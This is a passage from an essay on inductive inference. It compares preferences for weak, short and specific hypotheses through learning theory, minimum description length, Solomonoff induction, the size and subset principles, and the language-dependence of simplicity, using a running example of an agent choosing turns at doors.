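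In some trials, the shortest policies were easy to beat. After fourteen addition examples, only two strings remain, each missing one bit. Guessing both bits at random would succeed 25% of the time, and the shortest policies passed 24% of the time. Bennett compared only the two rules, so the results don't show how often a correct policy picked at random would have passed.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from weakness itself. The weakest policy that fits the examples would forbid only their incorrect completions and permit both values of the missing bit in every other string. It would always fail, because only one value is correct in each string. The weakest policies in the experiment passed up to 68% of the time, so the program's language must have been unable to express this policy, or its search must have missed it. Something besides the preference for weakness was therefore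 narrowing the choice.

Bennett's second measure supports the same conclusion. It is the share of correct strings that a policy permits, with no penalty for permitting incorrect ones, so the open policy would score 1. With fourteen addition examples, the weakest policies averaged .98 and the shortest .91. With six, the averages were .75 and .48. The weakest policies the program found therefore ruled out some correct strings that were not among the examples.

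The experiments are evidence that choosing the weakest hypothesis can be a useful rule for regular tasks in a suitable language. They don't test the proof, which uses a looser measure of success and averages over all tasks, most of which have no such regularity.

### Tests on neural networks

A more recent test uses neural networks that classify images. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce its error. Many researchers have thought that a network generalises better if training ends at a *flat minimum*. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) describes this as a minimum with a wide region around it where the error is roughly the same, but objects that flatness can change when someone expresses the same network with different parameters.

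*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) takes up this objection. Rewriting a network's weights can increase the measured curvature around a minimum about a hundredfold without changing any of the network's predictions. The paper proposes measuring weakness instead, which it defines as the volume of completions compatible with the function the network learned. Weakness depends on what the network does, so this kind of rewriting doesn't change it.

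The test used 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, weakness had a correlation of +0.374 with generalisation (p = 0.00012). The correlation for sharpness, the opposite of flatness, was −0.226, and simplicity did not predict generalisation (p = 0.848). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the correlation for weakness was +0.384 (p = 0.00008), and simplicity had some predictive value.

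These results support weakness as a modest predictor. Its correlation of 0.374 accounts for about 14% of the variation between networks. The negative correlation for sharpness means sharper networks tended to generalise worse, as supporters of flat minima would expect. With 100 networks, the margin of error on each correlation is roughly 0.2, so the difference in strength between the two could be partly due to chance.

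The paper also has an argument based on the amount of training data. On MNIST, networks trained with large batches of images had a generalisation advantage of 1.6% when there were 2,000 training images, but only 0.02% when there were 60,000. The author concludes that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder and not a cause. This conclusion is premature, because more data leaves fewer policies that fit, so any preference among them makes less difference. The effect of preferring weak policies could shrink in the same way even if that preference caused the better results on small datasets.

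*Position* (2025) gives a broader reason for caution, finding that many measures used to predict generalisation in deep learning are fragile. One measure, based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training examples, did track dataset complexity and the effect of adding data. Like weakness, it concerns the functions a network can compute and is insensitive to most details of training. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it would give the same value for all 100 networks in the MNIST test and couldn't explain why some generalised better than others.

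## When should a shorter or more specific hypothesis be preferred?

Two long-standing alternatives to choosing the weakest hypothesis are to prefer short hypotheses and to prefer hypotheses that rule out a great deal. Both preferences have mathematical arguments for them that depend on how the record of behaviour was produced.

### Few hypotheses are short

In a building with thousands of doors, an observer picks m doors independently and at random, watches what the agent does at each, and looks for a plain policy that matches all of it. A policy is bad if it gives the wrong direction at more than a fraction ε of the building's doors. A bad policy is right at a random door with probability below 1 − ε, so it is right at all m doors with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ.

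Any particular bad policy is therefore unlikely to fit a long record. But an observer who searches through enough of them may find one that fits by luck. The probability that at least one fits is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it matters how many there are. If the observer writes descriptions in 0s and 1s, fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ policies have descriptions of n bits or fewer, which gives

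P(some bad policy of at most n bits fits) < 2ⁿ⁺¹ (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If ε is 10%, 101 observations bring this bound below 5% for policies of up to 10 bits, and 167 observations do so for policies of up to 20 bits. Each extra bit therefore requires between six and seven more observations.

Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *Occam's Razor* (1987). Their version requires only a hypothesis that fits and is much shorter than the record, not the shortest one. This helps because finding the shortest can require a search too long to complete. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate proofs.

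The bound doesn't support "always left" in the four-door building. Two observations are far too few, and the doors weren't a random sample, because the layout kept the agent away from C and D.

It is also unclear how much brevity contributes. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 remark about arguments like this one, that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Any list of 2,000 policies gives the same protection, even if each policy takes a million bits to describe, provided the observer fixed the list before seeing the record. Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* makes the point with a parallel theorem for a method that picks from a small set of complex hypotheses. Limiting description length is one convenient way to fix a small list in advance.

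### What learning theory proves about simplicity

Sterkenburg concludes that learning theory can justify a preference for simple classes of hypotheses, but not for simple individual hypotheses. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures a class's richness as the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. The class of "always left" and "always right" has a VC dimension of 1 because it contains both answers for any one door, but no policy that goes left at one door and right at another. The class of all sixteen plain policies has a VC dimension of 4.

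Rewording the hypotheses doesn't change their VC dimension, which can be very different from the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because for any number of points, there is a set of that size where some value of α fits each possible pattern of labels.

The central theorem concerns examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If a class has a finite VC dimension d, then with enough examples the observed error of every hypothesis in it is probably close to its true error, whatever the distribution. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists. With m examples and an accepted failure probability of δ, the gap is at most of the order of

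√((d − log δ) / m).

Anyone who wants this guarantee therefore has to keep the class simple, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that the class contains a good hypothesis. If the class contains only "always left" and "always right", and the agent alternates between left and right, both hypotheses are poor, though that will probably be clear from a long record.

Sterkenburg (2026), a second paper with the main title *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the argument to classes too rich for the original guarantee. The learner divides such a class into a sequence of subclasses and adds a penalty to each hypothesis's observed error, which is larger for richer subclasses. One example has 100 nested subclasses, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the ordering is lucky and the best hypothesis is in the 25th subclass, the paper's formula gives an error allowance about 56% as large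 as the one for treating the whole class alike (taking δ as 5%). If the best hypothesis appears only in the hundredth, the allowance is only about 2% larger than the one for treating the whole class alike.

That helps little if the original allowance was already too large to be useful. Sterkenburg answers that the learner at least gets a warning, since choosing a hypothesis from a late subclass suggests that the ordering was poor and that the learner should start again. The argument supports settling on some ordering in advance but doesn't favour any particular one, so it gives an observer no reason to rank "always left" above "alternate left and right".

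### Minimum description length

A short hypothesis isn't much use if it gets the behaviour wrong. *Minimum description length* (MDL) deals with this by choosing the hypothesis h that minimises

L(h) + L(data given h),

where L is a length in bits. The second term is the cost of spelling out whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

Suppose an agent passes 100 doors and goes right at every tenth. A plain list of its turns takes 100 bits. In the observer's language, suppose "always left" takes 10 bits and "right at every tenth door, otherwise left" takes 25. With "always left", the observer needs about 7 more bits to give the number of exceptions and 44 to identify the ten doors, for a total of 61 bits. The longer rule has no exceptions, so the observer adds only the 7 bits that give their number, for a total of 32. MDL therefore selects the longer rule.

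Under minimum description length (MDL), weak hypotheses require more bits to encode the data. "Anything at any door" is a short hypothesis, but all 100 turns still have to be encoded. In general, if a hypothesis permits k equally likely outputs, each observation adds log₂ k bits to the description.

A related rule gives each hypothesis h a weight of 2^−L(h), where L(h) is the length of its description in bits. Learning theory provides a guarantee for this rule that is stronger for hypotheses with more weight. But Sterkenburg points out that the textbook authors who present the rule accept that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The guarantee depends on the learner choosing the description language before seeing the data. Otherwise an observer could invent a language in which a favourite hypothesis takes one bit.

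### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to use every hypothesis at once and still favour the short ones. The hypotheses are computer programs, and the record is a string x, for example with 0 for left and 1 for right. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb)/M(x). If only two programs reproduced the record, one of 10 bits that continued with left and one of 13 bits that continued with right, their weights would be in the ratio 8 to 1, and left would have a probability of 8/9.

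Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives a guarantee for weighted mixtures of this kind. If a mixture gives a predictor weight w, the mixture assigns any record at least w times the probability that the predictor assigns it. If loss is measured as −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, a predictor with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ can do better than the mixture by at most 20 bits in total, however long the record. The guarantee does not require the observations to be a random sample.

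But the proof works for any positive weights that add up to no more than 1, including weights that favour some long programs over shorter ones. Brevity matters only because this limit means that most programs in an infinite list must get very little weight. As in the counting bound, someone has to choose which hypotheses get more weight.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that Solomonoff's method solves the problem of induction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that the prior depends on the choice of computer and that no computer can calculate it. Hilary Putnam had shown in 1963 why some such limit is unavoidable. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. At each step, we calculate the predictor's forecast and choose a next symbol to which it gave a probability of at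 most one half. A real observer can therefore only approximate Solomonoff's prior.

### Networks that fit their data perfectly

Neural networks have revived the idea that simplicity explains good prediction. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks could learn random labels for their training images almost perfectly. The same networks, trained on the real labels, also predicted new images well. A class that can fit random labels is too rich for the classical guarantee that observed error is close to true error. Noise also limits how close they can be. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a network with no errors on its training data has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between observed and true error, however much data it had.

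A common explanation of why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well is that training favours the simplest of them, where "simplest" may mean smoothest, smallest in its weights or lowest in Kolmogorov complexity. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that this explanation appeals to the simplicity of individual models instead of classes of models. They know of no theorem, comparable to those for simple classes, that links an individual model's simplicity to good prediction. The nearest results are compression bounds, which are tight only when the networks that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen in advance.

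A preference for simple models may work because of facts about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have particular statistical patterns that networks are good at finding. If that is right, preferring simple models relies on an empirical assumption that has to hold in each domain separately. The same would apply to an observer who expects agents to turn the same way at every door.

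### The size principle

Preferring specific hypotheses means favouring those with the smallest extension, which is the opposite of preferring weak ones. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths derive this preference in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). They start from Bayes' rule, which makes a hypothesis's probability after the observations proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those observations if the hypothesis is true.

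Suppose each observation is an independent random draw from everything the true hypothesis permits. If h is true, each permitted behaviour has a probability of 1/|E(h)|. The probability of n observations is then

P(x₁, …, xₙ | h) = 1/|E(h)|ⁿ

if h permits them all, and 0 otherwise. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this the *size principle*. Among the hypotheses that fit, the one with the smallest extension gains most, and its advantage grows exponentially with n.

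At the doors, "left at A and B, anything at C and D" permits four complete behaviours, each with a turn at every door, and "anything at any door" permits sixteen. Suppose an observer sees three complete behaviours, and the agent goes left at A and B every time. The probability of this record is 1/4³ = 1/64 under the more specific hypothesis and 1/16³ = 1/4,096 under the other, a ratio of 64 to 1. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the more specific one now has a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5%.

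If the agent were free to turn either way at A and B, the probability of it going left all six times by coincidence would be 1/2⁶, or 1/64. Bennett stipulates that left is the only correct move at A, whereas under the size principle, the agent's left turns are evidence for this.

Used alone, this rule would favour a hypothesis that permits only the behaviours already seen, because that hypothesis has the smallest extension of all. If the three behaviours were all different, it would give the record a probability of 1/27, higher than 1/64, but it would also predict that the agent never does anything new. To avoid this, the observer has to exclude such hypotheses or give them a low prior probability.

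### When is behaviour a random sample?

The sampling assumption fits a teacher who picks examples at random from the things a word applies to, and an agent that is indifferent between its acceptable moves and chooses afresh each time. Many agents don't choose this way. A commuter might be willing to take any of sixteen routes but take the same one every day out of habit. Three mornings then amount to a single draw, and the ratio in the last example falls from 64:1 to 4:1. If the commuter has a favourite route, the record shows which one it is but little about which others the commuter would accept.

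Whether the record supports the more specific policy also depends on what determined the situations in it. The original record has one left turn at A and one at B. "Always left" permits four single moves in the building, and the policy that leaves C and D open permits six. If each observation is a random draw from all the moves a policy permits, across all doors, the record is (6/4)² = 2.25 times as likely under "always left". But if the layout or the observer determined the doors, both policies gave a left turn at A and at B a probability of 1, and the record supports neither over the other. The layout did determine the doors here, so the size principle gives no reason to expect a left turn at C.

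The calculation is different when the data label outputs as correct or incorrect. Someone picks the cases without regard to the answer, and the true hypothesis then determines each label. Every hypothesis that fits gives the labels a probability of 1, so this probability doesn't favour hypotheses with smaller extensions. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this *weak sampling*, and they call drawing examples from the extension *strong sampling*.

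Negative examples can rule out a hypothesis that is too broad. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes programs that learn logical rules from positive and negative examples. In one illustration, Alice is happy, but Bob, Claire and Dave are not. "Everyone is happy" is correct for Alice but wrong for the other three. The program can instead learn the more specific rule "lego builders who enjoy lego are happy", which fits all four.

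Bennett's tasks are also labelled, because the set of correct outputs marks every other output for the known inputs as incorrect. A record of behaviour rarely contains such labels, since it shows what the agent did but not what it would have refused. An observer who doesn't assume the agent chooses at random needs another source of evidence. The observer could, for example, lock the left-hand passage at A and see whether the agent goes right or turns back.

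### The subset principle

Children learning a language face a similar shortage of labels. They hear plenty of sentences, but adults seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. In *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980), Dana Angluin worked out when a learner can succeed from grammatical sentences alone. Each candidate language must have a finite "telltale" set of its sentences that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate within that language. Once the learner has heard the whole set, it can adopt the language without the risk that one of those smaller candidates is the right one.

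Robert Berwick applied this idea to children learning language in *The Acquisition of Syntactic Knowledge* (1985). Under the *subset principle*, a learner choosing between two languages, one contained in the other, should guess the smaller one first, because a learner who guesses too small will eventually hear a sentence that contradicts the guess, while one who guesses too large never will.

An observer who only watches the agent may never discover that a hypothesis is too weak. If the observer guesses that the agent accepts only left at A, the first right turn there will contradict the guess. But if the observer wrongly guesses that it accepts both, no turn ever will. Bennett counts this as an advantage of weak hypotheses, and it can be one for a policy that someone has to keep using. It is a disadvantage for an observer trying to find out what the agent accepts, because the mistake can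 go uncorrected forever.

The subset principle requires only that everything permitted eventually appears, not that sampling is random. It doesn't make the smaller hypothesis more probable on the current evidence. If sampling is random, the learner can also recover from a guess that is too large. In the example with extensions of 4 and 16, each observation reduces the odds of the larger hypothesis relative to the smaller one by a factor of four.

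Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, defend simple scientific theories in a similar way. They consider effects that may take a long time to appear but stay on record once they do, such as a first right turn at some door. A scientist who starts with the fewest effects and adds one only when the evidence requires it minimizes the worst-case number of changes of mind. A scientist who adds an effect earlier can have to return to the simpler theory after a long wait, and then change again when the effect appears. The theorem doesn't imply that the simpler theory is more likely to be true, and a scientist who adds an effect early may be lucky and never have to retract anything.

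They also object to defending simplicity on the grounds that simple hypotheses predict well. The number of ashtrays may predict cancer rates well, but a government can't learn from that what banning ashtrays would do. An observer who plans to move the lamps in the building has the same problem.

### Popper's bold hypotheses

Karl Popper preferred specific hypotheses for a different reason. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959), he measured a theory's *content* by what it forbids. "Always left" forbids fifteen of the sixteen complete behaviours, and the hypothesis that leaves C and D open forbids twelve. Popper accepted that a theory with more content is less probable, because it can be wrong in more ways. He and Bennett therefore agree about which of these hypotheses is safer, but Popper wanted scientists to take the risk because a bold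 theory is more open to testing.

If the observer can place the agent at C, "always left" is worth testing. A right turn would refute it, and a left turn would mean it passed a test it could have failed. The open hypothesis fits either result, so this test can't count against it. Popper's preference helps in deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't justify relying on "always left" before anyone has seen what the agent does at C.

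Sterkenburg notes that Vapnik connected VC dimension with Popper's idea of falsifiability. In the doors example, hypotheses that permit less have a lower VC dimension. As sets of plain policies, "always left" has a VC dimension of 0, the hypothesis that leaves C and D open has 2, and "anything at any door" has 4. A set that permits less gives a better guarantee to someone picking a plain policy from it, but it is also less likely to contain a good one.

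### Which rule fits which problem?

A preference for brevity and one for specificity can work together. If a hypothesis has a prior probability proportional to 2^−L(h) and the observations are random draws from its extension, the most probable hypothesis is the one that fits and minimises

L(h) + n log₂ |E(h)|.

With no observations, the shorter hypothesis is preferred. Each observation adds 4 bits to the total for a hypothesis with an extension of 16, and 2 bits for one with an extension of 4. If "anything at any door" is 8 bits shorter than "left at A and B, anything at C and D", its total is lower for the first three observations, equal at the fourth and higher from the fifth onwards. Specificity is therefore a better guide than length when there are many observations, provided the agent chooses at random from what it accepts.

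With labelled data the size term disappears, and the shortest hypothesis that fits is preferred. This is reasonable if the observer chose the language in advance and has reason to think that short descriptions in it suit the domain. Even without such a reason, considering only short hypotheses protects against one fitting by chance, provided that the record is a large random sample of the cases that matter.

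The subset principle suits a learner who sees only permitted examples, can't assume they are random, and has time to correct a guess that is too narrow. Popper's rule suits an observer who can run the next test before relying on the answer.

The weakest hypothesis suits an observer for whom wrongly forbidding something is worse than wrongly allowing it. How much worse it has to be depends on the evidence. After the three observations in the size-principle example, there is still a 1 in 65 chance that the agent accepts right turns at A and B. Someone deciding whether to brick up the right-hand passage at A should therefore leave it open if wrongly closing it would be more than 64 times as bad as needlessly keeping it open.

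## Do simplicity and weakness depend on the language used?

Suppose the agent faces north when it reaches doors A and B, and south when it reaches C and D. A left turn then takes it west at A and B but east at C and D. One observer describes its turns as left or right, and another uses compass directions. Both have seen it only at A and B, where it turned left and so went west.

Each observer picks the shortest plain policy that fits. The observer who describes turns as left or right picks "always left". The one who uses compass directions picks "always west", under which the agent turns right at C and D. Either observer can state the other's policy, but needs ten words to do it.

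| Policy | In left and right | In compass directions |
|---|---|---|
| Left at every door | "always left" | "west at A and B, east at C and D" |
| Left at A and B, right at C and D | "left at A and B, right at C and D" | "always west" |

The observers follow the same rule and predict opposite turns at C. Which policy seems more complicated depends on the terms used to describe it. "Always west" switches direction halfway through when described in terms of left and right, but in compass terms "always left" is the policy that switches.

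The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in the 1950s with the invented colour "grue", which describes things examined before a certain date if they are green, and all other things if they are blue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a version for computers. A string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one.

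### The invariance theorem

The standard reply is a theorem about universal programming languages, in which one can write any program that a computer can run. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x in the language U. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

for every x. The same is true with U and V swapped, though the constant may be different.

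The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in V that runs programs written in U. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest U program for x gives a V program for x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter. The compass observer could similarly add a dictionary entry, "left means west when facing north and east when facing south", and then use any description in terms of left and right. The length of the entry doesn't depend on the number of doors.

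The theorem puts no limit on c. For any string s, however long and patternless, we can define V so that the program 0 prints s, while a program starting with 1 runs its remaining bits as a U program. No string needs more than one extra bit in V compared with U, but s has a one-bit program in V. If s takes a million bits in U, the constant for translating from V back to U is at least 999,999.

The same trick changes predictions. In the earlier example of Solomonoff's prior, a 10-bit program continued the record with left and a 13-bit program continued it with right, so left had a probability of 8/9. Another language could run the second program when given the single bit 0, and put a 1 in front of every other program. The program for right would then be 1 bit long and the program for left 11 bits, so the odds would be about 1,024 to 1 in favour of right.

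Sterkenburg explains that it matters whether the languages or the sequence are chosen first. If someone fixes two languages and then lets a sequence grow, its complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. If the sequence comes first, the difference between its complexities in two languages chosen afterwards can be "literally anything". An observer who has recorded two left turns but not yet chosen a language is in the second case.

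If one policy is longer than another in U by more than the sum of the two translation constants, it is still longer in V. In a building with 1,000 doors, a patternless list of turns takes about 1,000 bits, and "always left" might take 20. Two 100-bit translation dictionaries can't reverse that order. But the gap between "always left" and "always west" is smaller than the dictionary, so which is shorter depends on the language. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the theorems proved in algorithmic information theory always hold for every universal machine, and no such theorem can settle which policy is shorter when the gap is this small.

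Another defence is that the language matters less and less as the record grows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* accepts that one can get any prediction from a short record by choosing a suitable machine, but argues that more data removes this freedom. If a computable process generates the record, all Solomonoff priors converge on its true probabilities, with probability 1. Sterkenburg points out that any two of these priors still disagree forever on some sequences, and credits *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* with the more practical objection that the convergence result applies to the exact priors, while two computable approximations may never agree.

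### An ideal agent with a bad language

Data can correct a bad choice of language only if the relevant data arrive. Leike and Hutter (2015) show what can happen when they don't in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight that shrinks with the length of the environment's shortest program, and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. They scale rewards so that an agent's total is between 0 and 1.

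For any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, its reward is 0 forever after. They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small positive ε.

While the agent follows π, the trap and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights don't change and the trap keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π earns nothing in the trap and at most 1 otherwise, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as doing so is worth more than ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI will stick to any policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum.

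In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the wrong machine keeps following π, although tossing a coin would do better. (If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment has no effect and it predicts well.)

The result also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence, the expected reward an agent would earn across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest when the measure and the agent use the same machine, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when they use different ones. On some machines, doing nothing is almost the best policy.

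A predictor doesn't face this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. If the sequence is computable, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes only by a constant. AIXI, by contrast, never finds out what would have happened if it had departed from π. Likewise, if the agent in the building never goes to C, no observation will correct whatever the observer's language implies about that door.

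### A vocabulary with every fact in it

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett cites Leike and Hutter's result and considers simplicity when the language is unrestricted. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, one of them holds in exactly the states where all the facts in a policy's list hold. That fact can replace the list, so every policy can have a length of one.

At the doors, the weaker policy consisted of "no right turn at A" and "no right turn at B". These hold together in six of the eight snapshots, and the set of those six is one of the 256 possible facts. The policy can therefore be stated as a single fact, which makes it as short as "left", but it still permits six outputs, while "left" permits four.

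The proof, like Bennett's example with letters, works only if completions must be full statements. Otherwise the replacement fact on its own would be a completion of itself but not of the original pair, so the two policies would have different extensions.

Counting bits instead of facts doesn't break the tie if all the facts have equally long names, because eight bits are enough to name any of the 256 facts. Giving some facts shorter names would break it, but someone would have to decide which ones.

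Simple explanations often predict well, which is puzzling if length is so arbitrary. Bennett argues that weakness causes good generalisation and simplicity merely accompanies it. Similarly, being picked up by an ambulance is associated with dying because serious injury leads to both. In a limited vocabulary, some policies need longer lists than others, and in a suitable one, the weak policies have the short lists.

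Bennett argues that natural selection tends to produce such vocabularies. It favours organisms that adapt well, which on Bennett's theory are those with weak policies. It also favours small vocabularies, because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with the number of facts. An organism under both pressures should end up able to express weak policies with few facts. Programming language designers face similar pressures, since they want a language to be versatile but not unwieldy.

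This account is plausible, but Bennett offers no measurements to support it. The paper's example has a vocabulary of two facts, each of which is shorter and weaker alone than the two together. This holds in any vocabulary, because adding a fact to a list never enlarges the list's extension. But the account has to explain cases where neither list contains the other, as with the two policies at the doors. An efficient language gives short names to what its users mention most often, and this produces Bennett's correlation only if they mostly mention weak policies.

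### Every prior is a simplicity prior in some code

*The Wrong Razor* proves that for any finite set of hypotheses, and any prior that gives each of them a probability above zero, some *prefix-free* code makes that prior a simplicity prior to within a factor of two. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends.

The proof is short. Give each hypothesis h, with prior probability P(h), a codeword of length

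L(h) = ⌈−log₂ P(h)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so

½ P(h) < 2^−L(h) ≤ P(h).

The weights 2^−L(h) therefore add up to no more than 1. Kraft's inequality, a standard result in coding theory, guarantees that a prefix-free code with these lengths exists.

Suppose an observer has seen the left turns at A and B and expects right turns at C and D for no good reason. The table gives a code for the four plain policies that fit the observed turns.

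| Turns at C and D | Prior | −log₂ P | Codeword | 2^−L |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| left, left | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1010 | 0.0625 |
| left, right | 0.2 | 2.32 | 100 | 0.125 |
| right, left | 0.3 | 1.74 | 01 | 0.25 |
| right, right | 0.4 | 1.32 | 00 | 0.25 |

In this code, "always left" is the most complex of the four. With such a code, the observer can describe a baseless hunch as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use the same construction in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* and conclude that "simplicity" can refer to any preference.

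The guarantees from learning theory still hold if the observer chose the code in advance, and they also apply to a preference for weakness. An observer could give "always left" and the weaker policy prior probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, in proportion to their extensions of four and six. Their codewords would then be two bits and one bit long, so the weaker policy would be the simpler one.

### Does weakness survive a change of language?

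*The Wrong Razor* also claims that recoding a hypothesis can change its length but never its weakness. This is true if recoding means renaming. For example, "always left" permits one complete behaviour whether an observer states it in two words or ten.

But languages also differ in how finely they divide up what can happen. For example, two policies that fit the record are "left at A, B and C, anything at D" and "left at A and B, right at C and D". With the eight snapshots, the first policy permits five outputs and the second permits four.

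Now suppose the right-hand passage at C leads to three staircases, and the observer adds facts to the vocabulary to say which staircase the agent takes. "Right at C" becomes three outputs instead of one. The table also gives each policy's chance of generalising under Bennett's original count.

| Policy | Outputs before | Chance before | Outputs after | Chance after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left at A, B and C, anything at D | 5 | 8/16 | 5 | 8/64 |
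| Left at A and B, right at C and D | 4 | 4/16 | 6 | 16/64 |

Both policies permit the same movements as before, but their ranking has reversed. If partial statements also count, adding a fact changes the totals even when it draws no new distinction. Including them can also reverse a ranking, as the recount of {z} and {j, k} showed.

If one policy permits everything another does and more, it remains the weaker of the two however finely the vocabulary divides the outputs. For example, "always left" will never become weaker than the policy that leaves C and D open. In every other case, a finer vocabulary can reverse which policy is weaker by splitting an output that only the stronger policy permits into enough parts.

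Bennett's solution is to let the agent's body determine the vocabulary. Weakness is supposed to survive recoding when it is measured on "embodied" constraints, which are expressed in the distinctions the agent can physically make. This is reasonable for an organism choosing its own policy, because it can't choose its senses. But an observer inferring another agent's policy has to decide whose distinctions to use, since the observer may see three staircases where the agent notices only a way out.

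Bennett (2026), in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, acknowledges that the extension of a policy in an embodied language has no direct analogue in neural networks, and describes this as an open problem. For continuous outcomes, *The Wrong Razor* replaces counting with a measure μ, which gives a size to each set of outcomes, and states that the result doesn't depend on how one parameterises the outcomes. This is true of any measure that one carries over to the new variables. Description length would also stay the same after a change of language if everyone kept the old codebook. Someone still has to choose μ, just as someone has to choose a base measure to define entropy for continuous outcomes.

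### Equally likely possibilities

Bennett's newer theorem assumes that unseen requirements are exchangeable, and the staircase example shows that this assumption also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose exactly one unseen output will be required and each is equally likely. A right turn at C has a probability of 1/4 before the observer distinguishes the staircases and 3/6 afterwards. Requirements are exchangeable in both descriptions, but the probabilities contradict each other and make different policies optimal.

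The *principle of indifference* is the rule that possibilities should have equal probabilities if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that this rule can give several answers to the same question. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

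If the ends of the chord are random points on the circle, the answer is 1/3, because with one end at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the opposite third of the circle. If the chord's distance from the centre is random, the answer is 1/2, because the chord must pass within half a radius of the centre. If its midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the question determines which to use.

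The uniform distribution in the no free lunch theorems also depends on the language used. It gives a left turn at C a probability of 1/2 if the language lists two possible moves, and 1/4 if it lists a left turn and three staircases.

Solomonoff's prior can also be seen as applying the principle of indifference, since it treats all programs of the same length as equally likely, as if each bit were chosen by tossing a coin. Sterkenburg notes that many other distributions over the bits of a program lead to the same class of universal priors. The appeal to indifference therefore doesn't single out any one of them.

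### The search for a natural language

One proposal for a less arbitrary language is to require short interpreters between it and some ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The requirement also wouldn't exclude their bad machines. Running the ordinary machine on the machine with the trap takes at most ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ extra bits, which is 7 when ε is 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction must describe π and ε, but both descriptions can be short.

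In 2010, Markus Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine. His method amounts to moving at random from machine to machine and weighting each by how often one lands on it in the long run. A move is more likely when the interpreter, the program that makes the current machine simulate the next, is short. However, no stable set of weights exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines themselves. If that prior includes every universal machine, the class of available priors is the same as before, so averaging over languages still leaves a choice of prior.

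*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) develops Solomonoff's suggestion to use the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This definition needs no programming language, but it is hard to see how an observer would find the smallest machine for "always left".

An observer could also choose the language that has worked best for other agents. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no free lunch problem applies to this choice too. If every sequence of learning problems is equally likely, a language's success on past problems is no evidence that it will work on the next one. Past success can guide the choice only if the observer already expects new problems to resemble old ones.

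Their own proposal is to replace simplicity with accessibility from an *information vantage point*, which consists of everything the observer already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy on the shelf can refer to it in three words. Formally, they give the universal machine a second input q that contains the observer's information, and apply Solomonoff's method to programs that can consult it. For any record x and any rival predictor with code p, they prove that

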